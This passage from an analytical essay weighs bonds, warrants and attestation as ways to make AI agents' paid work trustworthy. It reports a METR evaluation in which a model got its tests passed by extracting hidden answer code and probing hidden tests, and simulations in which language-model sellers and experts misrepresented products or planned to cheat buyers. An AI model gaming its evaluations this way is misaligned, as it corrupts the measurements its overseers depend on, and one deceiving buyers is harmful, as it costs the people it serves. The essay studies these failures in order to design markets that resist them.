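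*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on AlpacaEval data, a benchmark of 805 prompts. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The free signal was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters. Inspection meant paying $0.30 for a person to compare the answer with one from GPT-4. An answer that won this comparison was worth $2 to the buyer.

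The best contract paid $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. It inspected short answers and paid $0.47 for those that won. GPT-4o gave short answers only 11% of the time, so inspection cost the buyer about 3 cents per question. The buyer gained $1.00 per question, 14% more than under the best contract that didn't adapt to answer length. When Saig and colleagues repeatedly resampled the prompts, the adaptive contract was strictly better about 90% of the time. It also kept its advantage when they made inspection up to five times cheaper or more expensive.

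They also used data on six OpenAI models from SWE-bench, where agents fix real software bugs and tests check the repairs. The buyer ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. Under the best contract, when testing was cheap, the buyer ran the extra tests only if the agent had passed both of the first two. When testing cost more, the buyer ran them only if the agent had failed both, and at still higher costs the buyer never ran them.

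Saig and colleagues calculated the results from benchmark scores, so no provider actually responded to these contracts. The contracts require the buyer to know how often each model produces each signal, and in AlpacaEval a provider could easily change the length of its answers.

### Buyers who can leave at any time

The bond on 100 tasks assumed that the buyer would stay for all 100. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that familiar contracts can fail if the buyer can stop at any time.

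Paying for each success doesn't work if the buyer leaves after the first one, as it might if it wanted a single theorem proved. The provider then gets one payment however many attempts it makes, so it may prefer a cheap model that needs more attempts. In leaderboard data on coding agents, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost more than three times as much to run. Paying only for an unbroken run of successes doesn't work if the buyer leaves after the first failure, because the provider then never gets paid and has no reason to use the better model.

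Velasevic and colleagues instead base the payment on a running test of which model the provider seems to be using. The buyer keeps a score that starts at 1. After each result, the buyer multiplies the score by the probability of that result under the cheap model divided by its probability under the good one. If the cheap model succeeds 70% of the time and the good one 95%, each success multiplies the score by about 0.74 and each failure multiplies it by 6, so a provider needs six successes to make up for one failure. The provider gets a fixed payment if the score is at most 1 when the buyer leaves. Among contracts that make using the good model worthwhile for the provider no matter when the buyer leaves, this one has the smallest maximum payment.

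Under this rule, an honest provider earns nothing if its good model fails on the first task and the buyer leaves immediately. The buyer can be more lenient by raising the cut-off. If the provider gets paid whenever the score is no higher than 20, an honest one has at most a 5% chance of going unpaid, whatever the buyer's reason for leaving. But then providers that use the cheap model also get paid more often, so the buyer has to offer more to make the good model worthwhile.

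Buyers rarely know the success rates of models they can't see. Velasevic and colleagues give a version of the test that needs only a promised level of quality and gives the same protection to providers that keep the promise.

### Trusting the checker

All of these contracts need a checker that both sides trust. Mittal expects outside attesters to test agents and share the results with many buyers. To deter sellers from bribing attesters, Mittal argues that an attester should publish the test it ran and a signed transcript, so that anyone can rerun the test. Attestations would go into a public log whose entries nobody can edit. Website security already uses similar logs, which let outsiders spot certificates that an authority should not have issued.

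An attester could also post a bond and forfeit it to a harmed buyer if a rerun showed that the attester had inflated a score. It is safe to give the bond to the buyer because a rerun would also expose a false complaint. The bond may have to be very large. In the earlier example, a certificate covering 1,000 tasks was worth up to 2,500 to an unreliable agent. If others rerun one attestation in ten, the bond must exceed 25,000 to make a bribe of 2,500 unprofitable.

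Mittal concedes that collusion can still be profitable until buyers notice that certified agents do worse than promised. Also, no one can tell from a log whether an attester chose tests on which its client happened to do well. Sellers can train on a test that anyone can rerun, unless the attester pays for new questions each time.

AI judges are cheaper than lawyers, but they often make the same mistakes as one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges choose the better of two answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent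 judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. Using a different kind of judge may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built specifically for grading made many of the same errors as general language models.

Judges also share errors with the agents they judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrates models more accurate than itself, because it rejects right answers to questions it would have got wrong.

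This is worse for a bond than random error. Suppose a judge catches 40% of each agent's failures. It never rejects an unreliable agent's good work, but it rejects 10.5% of a reliable agent's, because the reliable agent solves problems that the judge can't. The judge then rejects 12% of each agent's work overall, so no bond separates them. Pooling results from many tasks doesn't help, because the rates are the same. To discover the problem, the platform would have to compare the judge's verdicts on each agent with answers it knows to be right.

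### When the agent cheats on the test

Even an automatically scored test may not settle how good an agent is. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another it submitted partial work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

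| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A certificate for tasks of up to 24 hours would depend entirely on which rule the attester used, so the contract has to state before work starts whether cheating counts as failure. Even the strictest rule can only count detected cheating as failure.

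METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reports changing no conclusions as a result, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An attester that depends on a seller for access may have the same difficulty.

### Which tasks can carry a bond

Bonds suit work whose failures are easy to find, quick to appear, and clearly the agent's fault. Code that comes with good tests qualifies if the agent can't read or alter the tests. Deliveries usually qualify too, because the buyer can see that a file is missing or the wrong product has arrived. Forecasts qualify once the event has happened, but the platform has to score many of them together because one outcome is weak evidence of whether an 80% forecast was good.

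Bindschaedler and colleagues make a similar distinction for accidental damage. If an agent deletes too many rows from a database, the operator first restores a saved copy, and the bond pays for whatever is still missing. The protocol settles the claim automatically if the database provider has signed the records or anyone can reproduce them. It sends covered claims with weaker evidence to arbitration. The protocol excludes leaked data, irreversible payments and damaged reputations because nobody can put a reliable limit on the loss in advance. In tests on a simulated database, bonds cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permissions and local repairs alone. An ordinary escrow service run by one company did equally well, so the protocol's blockchain matters only if the parties don't trust such a company.

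Failures in advice are much harder to find. Good investment advice can still lose a client money, and a client who ignores bad advice may never find out that it was bad. The platform could require a bond on the parts it can check, such as whether the sources exist and the sums are right, but the agent would then have reason to neglect everything else. Research on contracts has mostly avoided tasks of this kind. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), for example, tested its contracts on two benchmarks with known answers and left tasks without known answers to future research.

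Long projects tie up the bond until the result is known. If an operator's cost of capital is 10% a year, the cost of tying up a bond of 8.33 cancels a reliable agent's gain from the guarantee in a little over eight months. The client may also change its instructions during the project, so the two sides can disagree about whose fault a failure was. Splitting the project into stages releases the money sooner, but an agent can pass the check at every stage and still deliver software whose parts don't work together.

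## How AI agents and people behave when offered the choice

The case for menus assumes that agents identify and choose the contract that pays them best. But a language model might be honest even when dishonesty pays more, or might overlook a better offer, and buyers might ignore which contract it chose. One test is to offer a menu to agents of known reliability and see which contract each one picks. Several experiments come close, but each leaves out part of this test.

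### An optional warrant for AI sellers

Lei and colleagues also simulated the online shop they used to illustrate the theory of truth warrants. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. In each round, each seller decided what to make and how to advertise it. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying, and then rated the seller. Ratings were the buyers' only protection in one version of the market, while in the other sellers could also attach a warrant. Each version ran five times.

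The platform fixed the prices, so sellers could compete only on quality and honesty. An honest high-quality sale earned the seller 4 and a false one earned 6, or −2 if a buyer successfully challenged its warrant. As in the theory, a false warranted sale paid less than an honest high-quality one if the chance of a challenge, *p*, was above one quarter. Buyers had good reason to challenge, since a challenge cost 1 and won them 8.

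That threshold compares one sale with another, but sellers also had a production budget of 18 per round, enough for nine low-quality products or for four high-quality ones and one low-quality one. An honest seller could therefore earn at most 17 a round, and a dishonest one 54. If deposits don't count against the budget, a seller who makes nine false warranted claims has expected earnings of 54 − 72*p*. Lying about all nine then pays less than complete honesty only if *p* is above about 51%.

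| Average per run | Ratings alone | Ratings and optional warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality sales | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Misrepresented sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

When warrants were available, misrepresented sales fell from 13% to 3% of the total. The drop is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, even with only five runs of each version. Sellers also produced more, spending about 92% of their production budgets compared with 64% under ratings alone. The extra production explains much of the rise in profits.

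The warrants' success is harder to explain. Buyers bought every product on sale in both versions, so a seller could have made false claims without a warrant, still sold the products, and kept the full 6. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a rational seller would have done this. In the separating outcome their theory describes, buyers would instead have refused any product claimed to be high quality without a warrant.

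The profit totals also match the sales figures exactly if no seller lost a deposit. For example, 364.6 honest sales at 4 each, 83 at 1 and 14 false ones at 6 add up to the reported profit of 1,625.4. Either the 14 false sales had no warrants, buyers never challenged them, or the totals leave out the penalties.

Sellers may have expected buyers to avoid products without warrants, because the sellers' instructions warned that buyers might not buy everything. Or the warrant instructions may have steered GPT-4o towards honesty by spelling out the penalty for misleading claims. Rerunning the market with warrants that nobody could challenge would help to distinguish these explanations. If misrepresentation fell just as much, the wording rather than the deposit would be responsible.

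GPT-4o was also much more honest than a profit-maximising seller would have been. With ratings alone and buyers who bought everything, such a seller would have listed nine false products every round, or 900 per run for the ten sellers together. The GPT-4o sellers listed 45.8 per run in one set of runs with ratings alone and 131.6 in another. This difference between experiments with the same payoffs was larger than the difference between markets with and without warrants.

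Lei and colleagues also tested whether warrants still worked when sellers were under financial pressure. They began some runs by sending sellers a message about rising platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt.

| Message to sellers | Misrepresented sales, ratings alone | Misrepresented sales, with warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Rising fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Urgent debt | 9.6 | 1.0 |

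They suggest that warrants had little effect in the price war because competition reduced honest sellers' margins. But the simulation's prices and costs stayed the same, so sellers were responding to the message, not to a loss of profit. The difference between 9.8 and 8.0 is also well within the variation between runs.

### What the sellers planned and what they did

During some runs with ratings alone, Lei and colleagues asked the sellers about their plans. Every seller chose the option of selling low quality in a final round. Sellers favoured taking a new identity to escape bad reviews in 63% of answers, and exploiting buyers at the start, before any ratings were visible, in about 43%.

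These were answers to hypothetical questions with two options each. In the question about identities, for instance, sellers had to suppose that they had already received many bad reviews for fraud. Human sellers do sometimes cheat before they leave a market, and Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left.

The simulated sellers showed little sign of rushing to cheat at the end, although they always knew which round was the last. In the ratings-only runs that Lei and colleagues compared with warrants, the ten sellers together made only 10 to 13 low-quality products a round from the second round onwards, including honestly advertised ones, when they could have made 90. Sellers in the runs with the questions changed identity about 11 times per run, so they did more than talk about it.

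The experiment can't show whether a menu would sort reliable agents from unreliable ones, because the sellers had no fixed types. The same model played every seller with the same instructions, and any seller could make high- or low-quality products. The warrant could therefore only separate true claims from false ones. The platform also had access to every product's true quality and enforced every successful challenge.

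GPT-4o is also an old model. A newer one might find that false claims sell just as well without a warrant. GPT-5.6 Sol, which obtained hidden answers in METR's tests, seems more likely to look for such a loophole.

### AI sellers with human buyers

The fully simulated market followed an experiment in which 250 people took part in about 5,000 rounds of product sales (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025, *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*). According to Lei and colleagues, language models acted as the sellers and the people as the buyers. With ratings alone, the AI sellers turned to deceptive advertising, and warrants reduced it.

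*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces*, a working paper by the same researchers, seems to describe the same experiment but focuses on sales. It estimates that warrants increased sales nearly twice as much as reputation did (regression coefficients of 0.31 and 0.16). This comparison is hard to interpret, because a product either has a warrant or doesn't, while the coefficient for reputation depends on the scale used to measure reputation. The first sale also came much sooner for products with warrants.

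The more useful result is that human buyers apparently responded to warrants. A menu works only if buyers treat guaranteed and unguaranteed work differently, and the GPT-4o buyers bought everything. Warrants could especially help new sellers, who have no ratings to show. But the sellers had no fixed types, so the experiment tested whether a stake makes AI sellers more honest, not whether it reveals which ones are reliable.

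### Honest-looking prices from selfish experts

Some buyers can't judge a service even after receiving it. A driver whose car runs again may not know whether it needed the expensive repair. Economists call such services *credence goods*, and much of what AI agents sell, including legal and financial advice, is similar.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated this kind of market with GPT-5.1 on both sides. Four experts competed for four buyers. Each buyer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the experts could tell which. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

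In one version, buyers could verify which treatment they received but not whether it was the right one. An expert can then show that it has no reason to cheat by charging 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, because it earns 1 on either. An expert with unequal markups is tempted to choose whichever treatment earns more. In theory, buyers recognise this, and competition leads every expert to charge 3 and 7.

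Erlei and Meub gave experts one of four sets of instructions and ran 50 single-round markets with each set. The table below shows average prices, rounded to whole numbers. The buyer's gain is what a buyer would gain on average at those prices if the selfish and default experts always used the cheap treatment and the others always used the right one, which is roughly what the experts intended.

| Experts' instructions | Price of cheap and expensive treatment | Markups | Buyer's average gain | Did buyers come? |
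|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 5 and 9 | 3 and 3 | 0 | No |
| No stated objective | 4 and 7 | 2 and 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Care only about fairness | 6 and 8 | 4 and 2 | 3 | No |
| Maximise the combined payoff | 2 and 3 | 0 and −3 | 7.5 | Yes |

Only the selfish experts used the equal markups that are supposed to indicate honesty, and they still planned to cheat, even though cheating earned them nothing extra. The fair experts were mostly honest, but their prices seemed to give them an incentive to use the cheap treatment. A buyer that trusted equal markups would therefore have chosen the experts who planned to cheat.

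The buyers responded to low prices and didn't look at markups. As a result, they accepted experts with no stated objective, who left them worse off than staying out of the market, and rejected fair experts who would have left them better off.

This is a problem for menus that rely on buyers to interpret an agent's choice. In the running example, a buyer that looks only at price will hire an agent under the plain contract at 7 rather than pay 9.5 for a guarantee. The premium would disappear, and reliable agents would have no reason to post a bond. A platform can itself promise the premium, but it still has to find buyers willing to pay for the guaranteed work.

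Playing for 16 rounds lowered prices and led almost all buyers to use the experts, but it didn't make the experts much more honest. Erlei and Meub compared the results with an earlier experiment on people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. The table shows how often experts gave the cheap treatment for a big problem when buyers couldn't verify treatments.

| | Buyers can't recognise experts | Buyers can recognise experts |
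|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 99.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |

Each buyer knew only its own history with the experts, so these reputations were weaker than public ratings. Even so, GPT-5.1 buyers made poor use of them. In markets with selfish experts whom buyers could recognise, the four buyers together earned about 55 over the 16 rounds, less than the 102 they would have earned by staying out.

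A binding rule that experts must solve each buyer's problem worked better in the single-round markets. Every buyer entered, whatever instructions the experts had. The selfish experts and those without a stated objective overcharged, which transferred money from buyers to experts, but every problem was still solved. The simulation enforced the rule perfectly, which would be much harder in a real market for advice.

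Each market contained only one kind of expert, so the experiment couldn't show whether honest and selfish experts would separate when buyers could choose between them. The experts' instructions mattered far more than whether buyers could verify the treatment. An operator writes those instructions, and a buyer usually can't see them.

Letting buyers see an agent's objective may help. Erlei and Meub describe an earlier experiment by Erlei in which human experts could delegate their decisions to a language model whose objective buyers could read. Experts who cared about other people could then win customers from selfish ones. Choosing a public objective is like choosing a contract from a menu, and it can separate the two kinds of expert if the model follows the objective. Someone would have to check that an agent on sale was running on its operator's published instructions.

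### Eight models in one labour market

Mixing different models in the same market should make sorting easier to observe. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, put eight models and two simple rule-based programs into a simulated freelance platform. In each of 100 rounds, an agent could bid for jobs or spend the round training. Nobody could see an agent's skill directly. The platform chose among bids by price and reputation, which depended on the agent's past performance.

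| | Share of the market | Winning price as a share of the client's budget | Rounds spent training | Reputation out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 2.9% | 3.34 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 1.9% | 2.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 13.0% | 3.36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 0% | 2.68 |

These four models used quite different strategies under the same rules. GPT-OSS-120B bid low and won nearly every job it tried for, while Gemini 2.5 Flash spent more time improving. A client couldn't have used price to judge quality, because GPT-OSS-120B charged the least and had nearly the best reputation, while Llama 4 Maverick charged much more and had the worst reputation of the eight.

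Skill in the main experiments was a number inside the simulation that rose with training, so the results don't show which model is the most reliable. The agents also didn't choose their contracts. The platform paid every agent a flat fee in some markets and paid according to the quality of the work in others. Clients' average outcome score was 0.31 under flat fees and 0.66 under performance pay. Agents also trained more on average under performance pay, although how much more depended on how the reputation system worked.

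A platform could test a menu of payment options by letting agents choose between them. In the running example, an agent might choose between a flat fee of 7 per task and 9.9 per successful task. Performance pay would average 9.41 per task for a reliable agent and 6.93 for an unreliable one, so the reliable agent should choose it and the unreliable agent should prefer the flat fee.

An agent can make that choice well only if it knows how good it is. Chiu and colleagues found that agents earned more when their written reasoning showed a realistic view of their own competitiveness, but that models didn't reason this way consistently. Agents told to assess themselves captured 14.8% of the market on average, compared with 10.2% for those without that instruction. A menu might therefore fail to sort agents simply because they haven't thought about their own failure rates, and a better prompt might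 fix this. The same prompt could help an opportunistic agent notice when imitating reliable agents is profitable.

### When people choose their own rules

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) ran a laboratory experiment in which people chose between two groups before each of 30 rounds. In both groups, members decided how much of their money to contribute to a common fund that benefited everyone in the group. In one group, members could also pay to fine or reward each other after seeing the contributions.

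Most people initially chose the group without sanctions. Contributions there collapsed, and people kept moving to the group with sanctions until nearly everyone was in it and contributing generously. Even people who had contributed little before began to contribute once they moved.

The choice of group therefore no longer showed who was cooperative, but this was a good outcome because behaviour had improved. A guaranteed contract could also improve the behaviour of opportunistic agents, but not of low-skill ones, which can't choose to fail less often.

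Michael Kosfeld and Ferdinand von Siemens reach the opposite result in a theoretical model of employers and workers. Some workers are selfish and respond only to money, while others are willing to help their co-workers if their co-workers do the same. Employers can't tell the two types apart, but can offer different incentives, and competition leads the two types to work for different firms. Some firms end up with much more teamwork than others, even though all firms start out the same.

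Cooperative workers in this model help only if their colleagues also help, so it matters a great deal to them whom they work with. An AI agent that works alone and cares only about its pay has no such reason to join other reliable agents. It might have one if agents under the guarantee shared their losses or a reputation, since each would then want the others to be reliable.

Lei and colleagues describe an experiment by Nichols, Mazar and others in which people could choose to attach warrants to what they shared. People with this option shared more true information and less false information, and readers judged the messages with warrants more accurate. Like the evidence on AI sellers, these results are about individual claims, not about who was trustworthy.

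### Nearly a million trading cards

The largest body of evidence on sellers' choices comes from listings of Pokémon cards on eBay. A card's value depends heavily on its condition, which buyers can't inspect before paying. Sellers can say nothing about the condition, grade the card themselves, or pay a company to grade it. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* examines 960,029 listings by about 60,000 sellers. Sellers said nothing about the condition in 63% of listings, graded the card themselves in 33%, and used a grading company in 4%.

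Sellers with better reputations graded more cards themselves and used professional graders less, but the effect was small. One more point on the study's reputation scale raised the odds of self-grading (as opposed to making no claim) by about 6% and lowered the odds of professional grading by about 5%. The card's value was much more strongly associated with the choice. Sellers were more likely to pay for grading on valuable cards and to grade cheap ones themselves.

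Buyers seem to have considered sellers' reputations. Relative to the market value of the cards they sold, sellers with better reputations got higher prices for cards they had graded themselves, but slightly lower prices for cards a company had graded. Reputation should matter less when a company vouches for the card, but the study offers no ready explanation for why a better reputation would lower the price.

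The study's model explains this division by what each seller stands to lose. Suppose that 30% of cards are good, bad cards are worth nothing, and professional grading costs 0.2. A top-rated seller that lies about a card loses 0.5 in future business. If buyers fully believed its claims, they would pay the full value of a good card instead of the 30% they pay for a card without a claim, so the seller would gain 0.7 of that value by lying. Lying is therefore unprofitable if a good card is worth less than 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71.

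For more valuable cards, some sellers lie and buyers start to discount the claim. The price of a self-graded card settles where lying is no better than saying nothing, which is 0.3 of the card's value plus the 0.5 that a liar would lose. A seller with a good card who pays for grading instead receives its full value minus 0.2, which is better once the card is worth more than 1. A seller with half as much reputation to lose can be believed only for cards worth up to about 0.36, and does better by paying for grading above about 0.64.

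The listings fit this pattern, since better-rated sellers used professional graders only at higher card values. But buyers can see both reputation and card value, and sorting by them doesn't show that honest sellers chose differently from dishonest ones. Establishing that difference would require data on the true condition of the cards that sellers graded themselves or said nothing about.

Agents might divide up in a similar way. Well-known agents would vouch for their own work on small jobs, and new agents, or agents doing expensive jobs, would pay for a certificate or post a bond. The large share of sellers who made no claim suggests that a platform shouldn't expect most agents to use a guarantee, or assume that those without one are unreliable. A reliable agent may decide that proving its quality on a cheap job isn't worth the cost.

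(Certification is also easier for cards, because a graded card, unlike a certified agent, stays the same after the test.)

### An experiment that would test a menu

A better experiment would begin by measuring agents' reliability on tasks their operators had never seen. It would include reliable agents that succeed about 95% of the time, low-skill agents that succeed about 70% of the time, and opportunistic agents that can use either a good model or a cheap one and keep the savings. Each group should contain several models, so that researchers don't mistake a quirk of one model for a difference between types.

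Every agent would see its own past results and then choose one of the two contracts in the running example or take its outside option. The instructions should use neutral names for the contracts and avoid words such as "honest" and "truth". The researcher would compare these markets with some that offer only the plain contract and some that require every agent to post a bond.

Changing the size of the bond would show whether agents were responding to incentives. With a bond of 5, every type of agent earns more from the guarantee than from the plain contract, so all of them should take it. With a bond of 10, low-skill agents should switch to the plain contract while reliable ones keep the guarantee. If agents made the same choices with both bonds, they would be responding to something else, perhaps the way the instructions described the guarantee.

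The experiment would have to be long. With a bond of 10, a low-skill agent earns on average only 0.5 less per task under the guarantee than under the plain contract. Because it loses the bond at random, an agent that didn't calculate its expected earnings would have trouble noticing the difference. The difference would reach twice the standard error of the agent's average earnings only after about 340 tasks. Lei and colleagues simulated markets that lasted 10 rounds, and Erlei and Meub simulated markets that lasted 16.

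Low-skill agents would learn to avoid the guarantee faster if the bond were larger. With a bond of 15, a low-skill agent averages only 5 under the guarantee, and about 50 tasks would be enough for it to learn this. A reliable agent would still average 8.75, slightly more than it could earn elsewhere. The smallest workable bond costs reliable agents the least, but it may not be the best one if agents learn by trial and error, because unreliable agents may take a very long time to discover that they should avoid the guarantee.

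Unreliable agents would also need time and opportunity to learn to imitate reliable ones. The platform could use planted tasks with a recognisable pattern as checks in half of the markets, and check randomly chosen finished work in the other half. Agents could discuss their experiences between rounds, as sellers of real services do. Throughout, the researcher would compare the number of failures detected with the true number, which only the researcher would know.

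Suppose the types separate at first, and then the opportunistic agents gradually move to the guaranteed contract. If they still fail on 30% of buyers' tasks, they have learned to imitate reliable agents, and the menu no longer separates the types. If their failure rate has fallen to 5%, the guarantee has made them reliable, much as the group with sanctions turned people into contributors.

Some markets should have human buyers and others AI buyers, and both should be free to refuse an agent's work. If AI buyers again choose on price alone, agents that post a bond won't earn the premium that makes posting it worthwhile, even if agents sort themselves perfectly.
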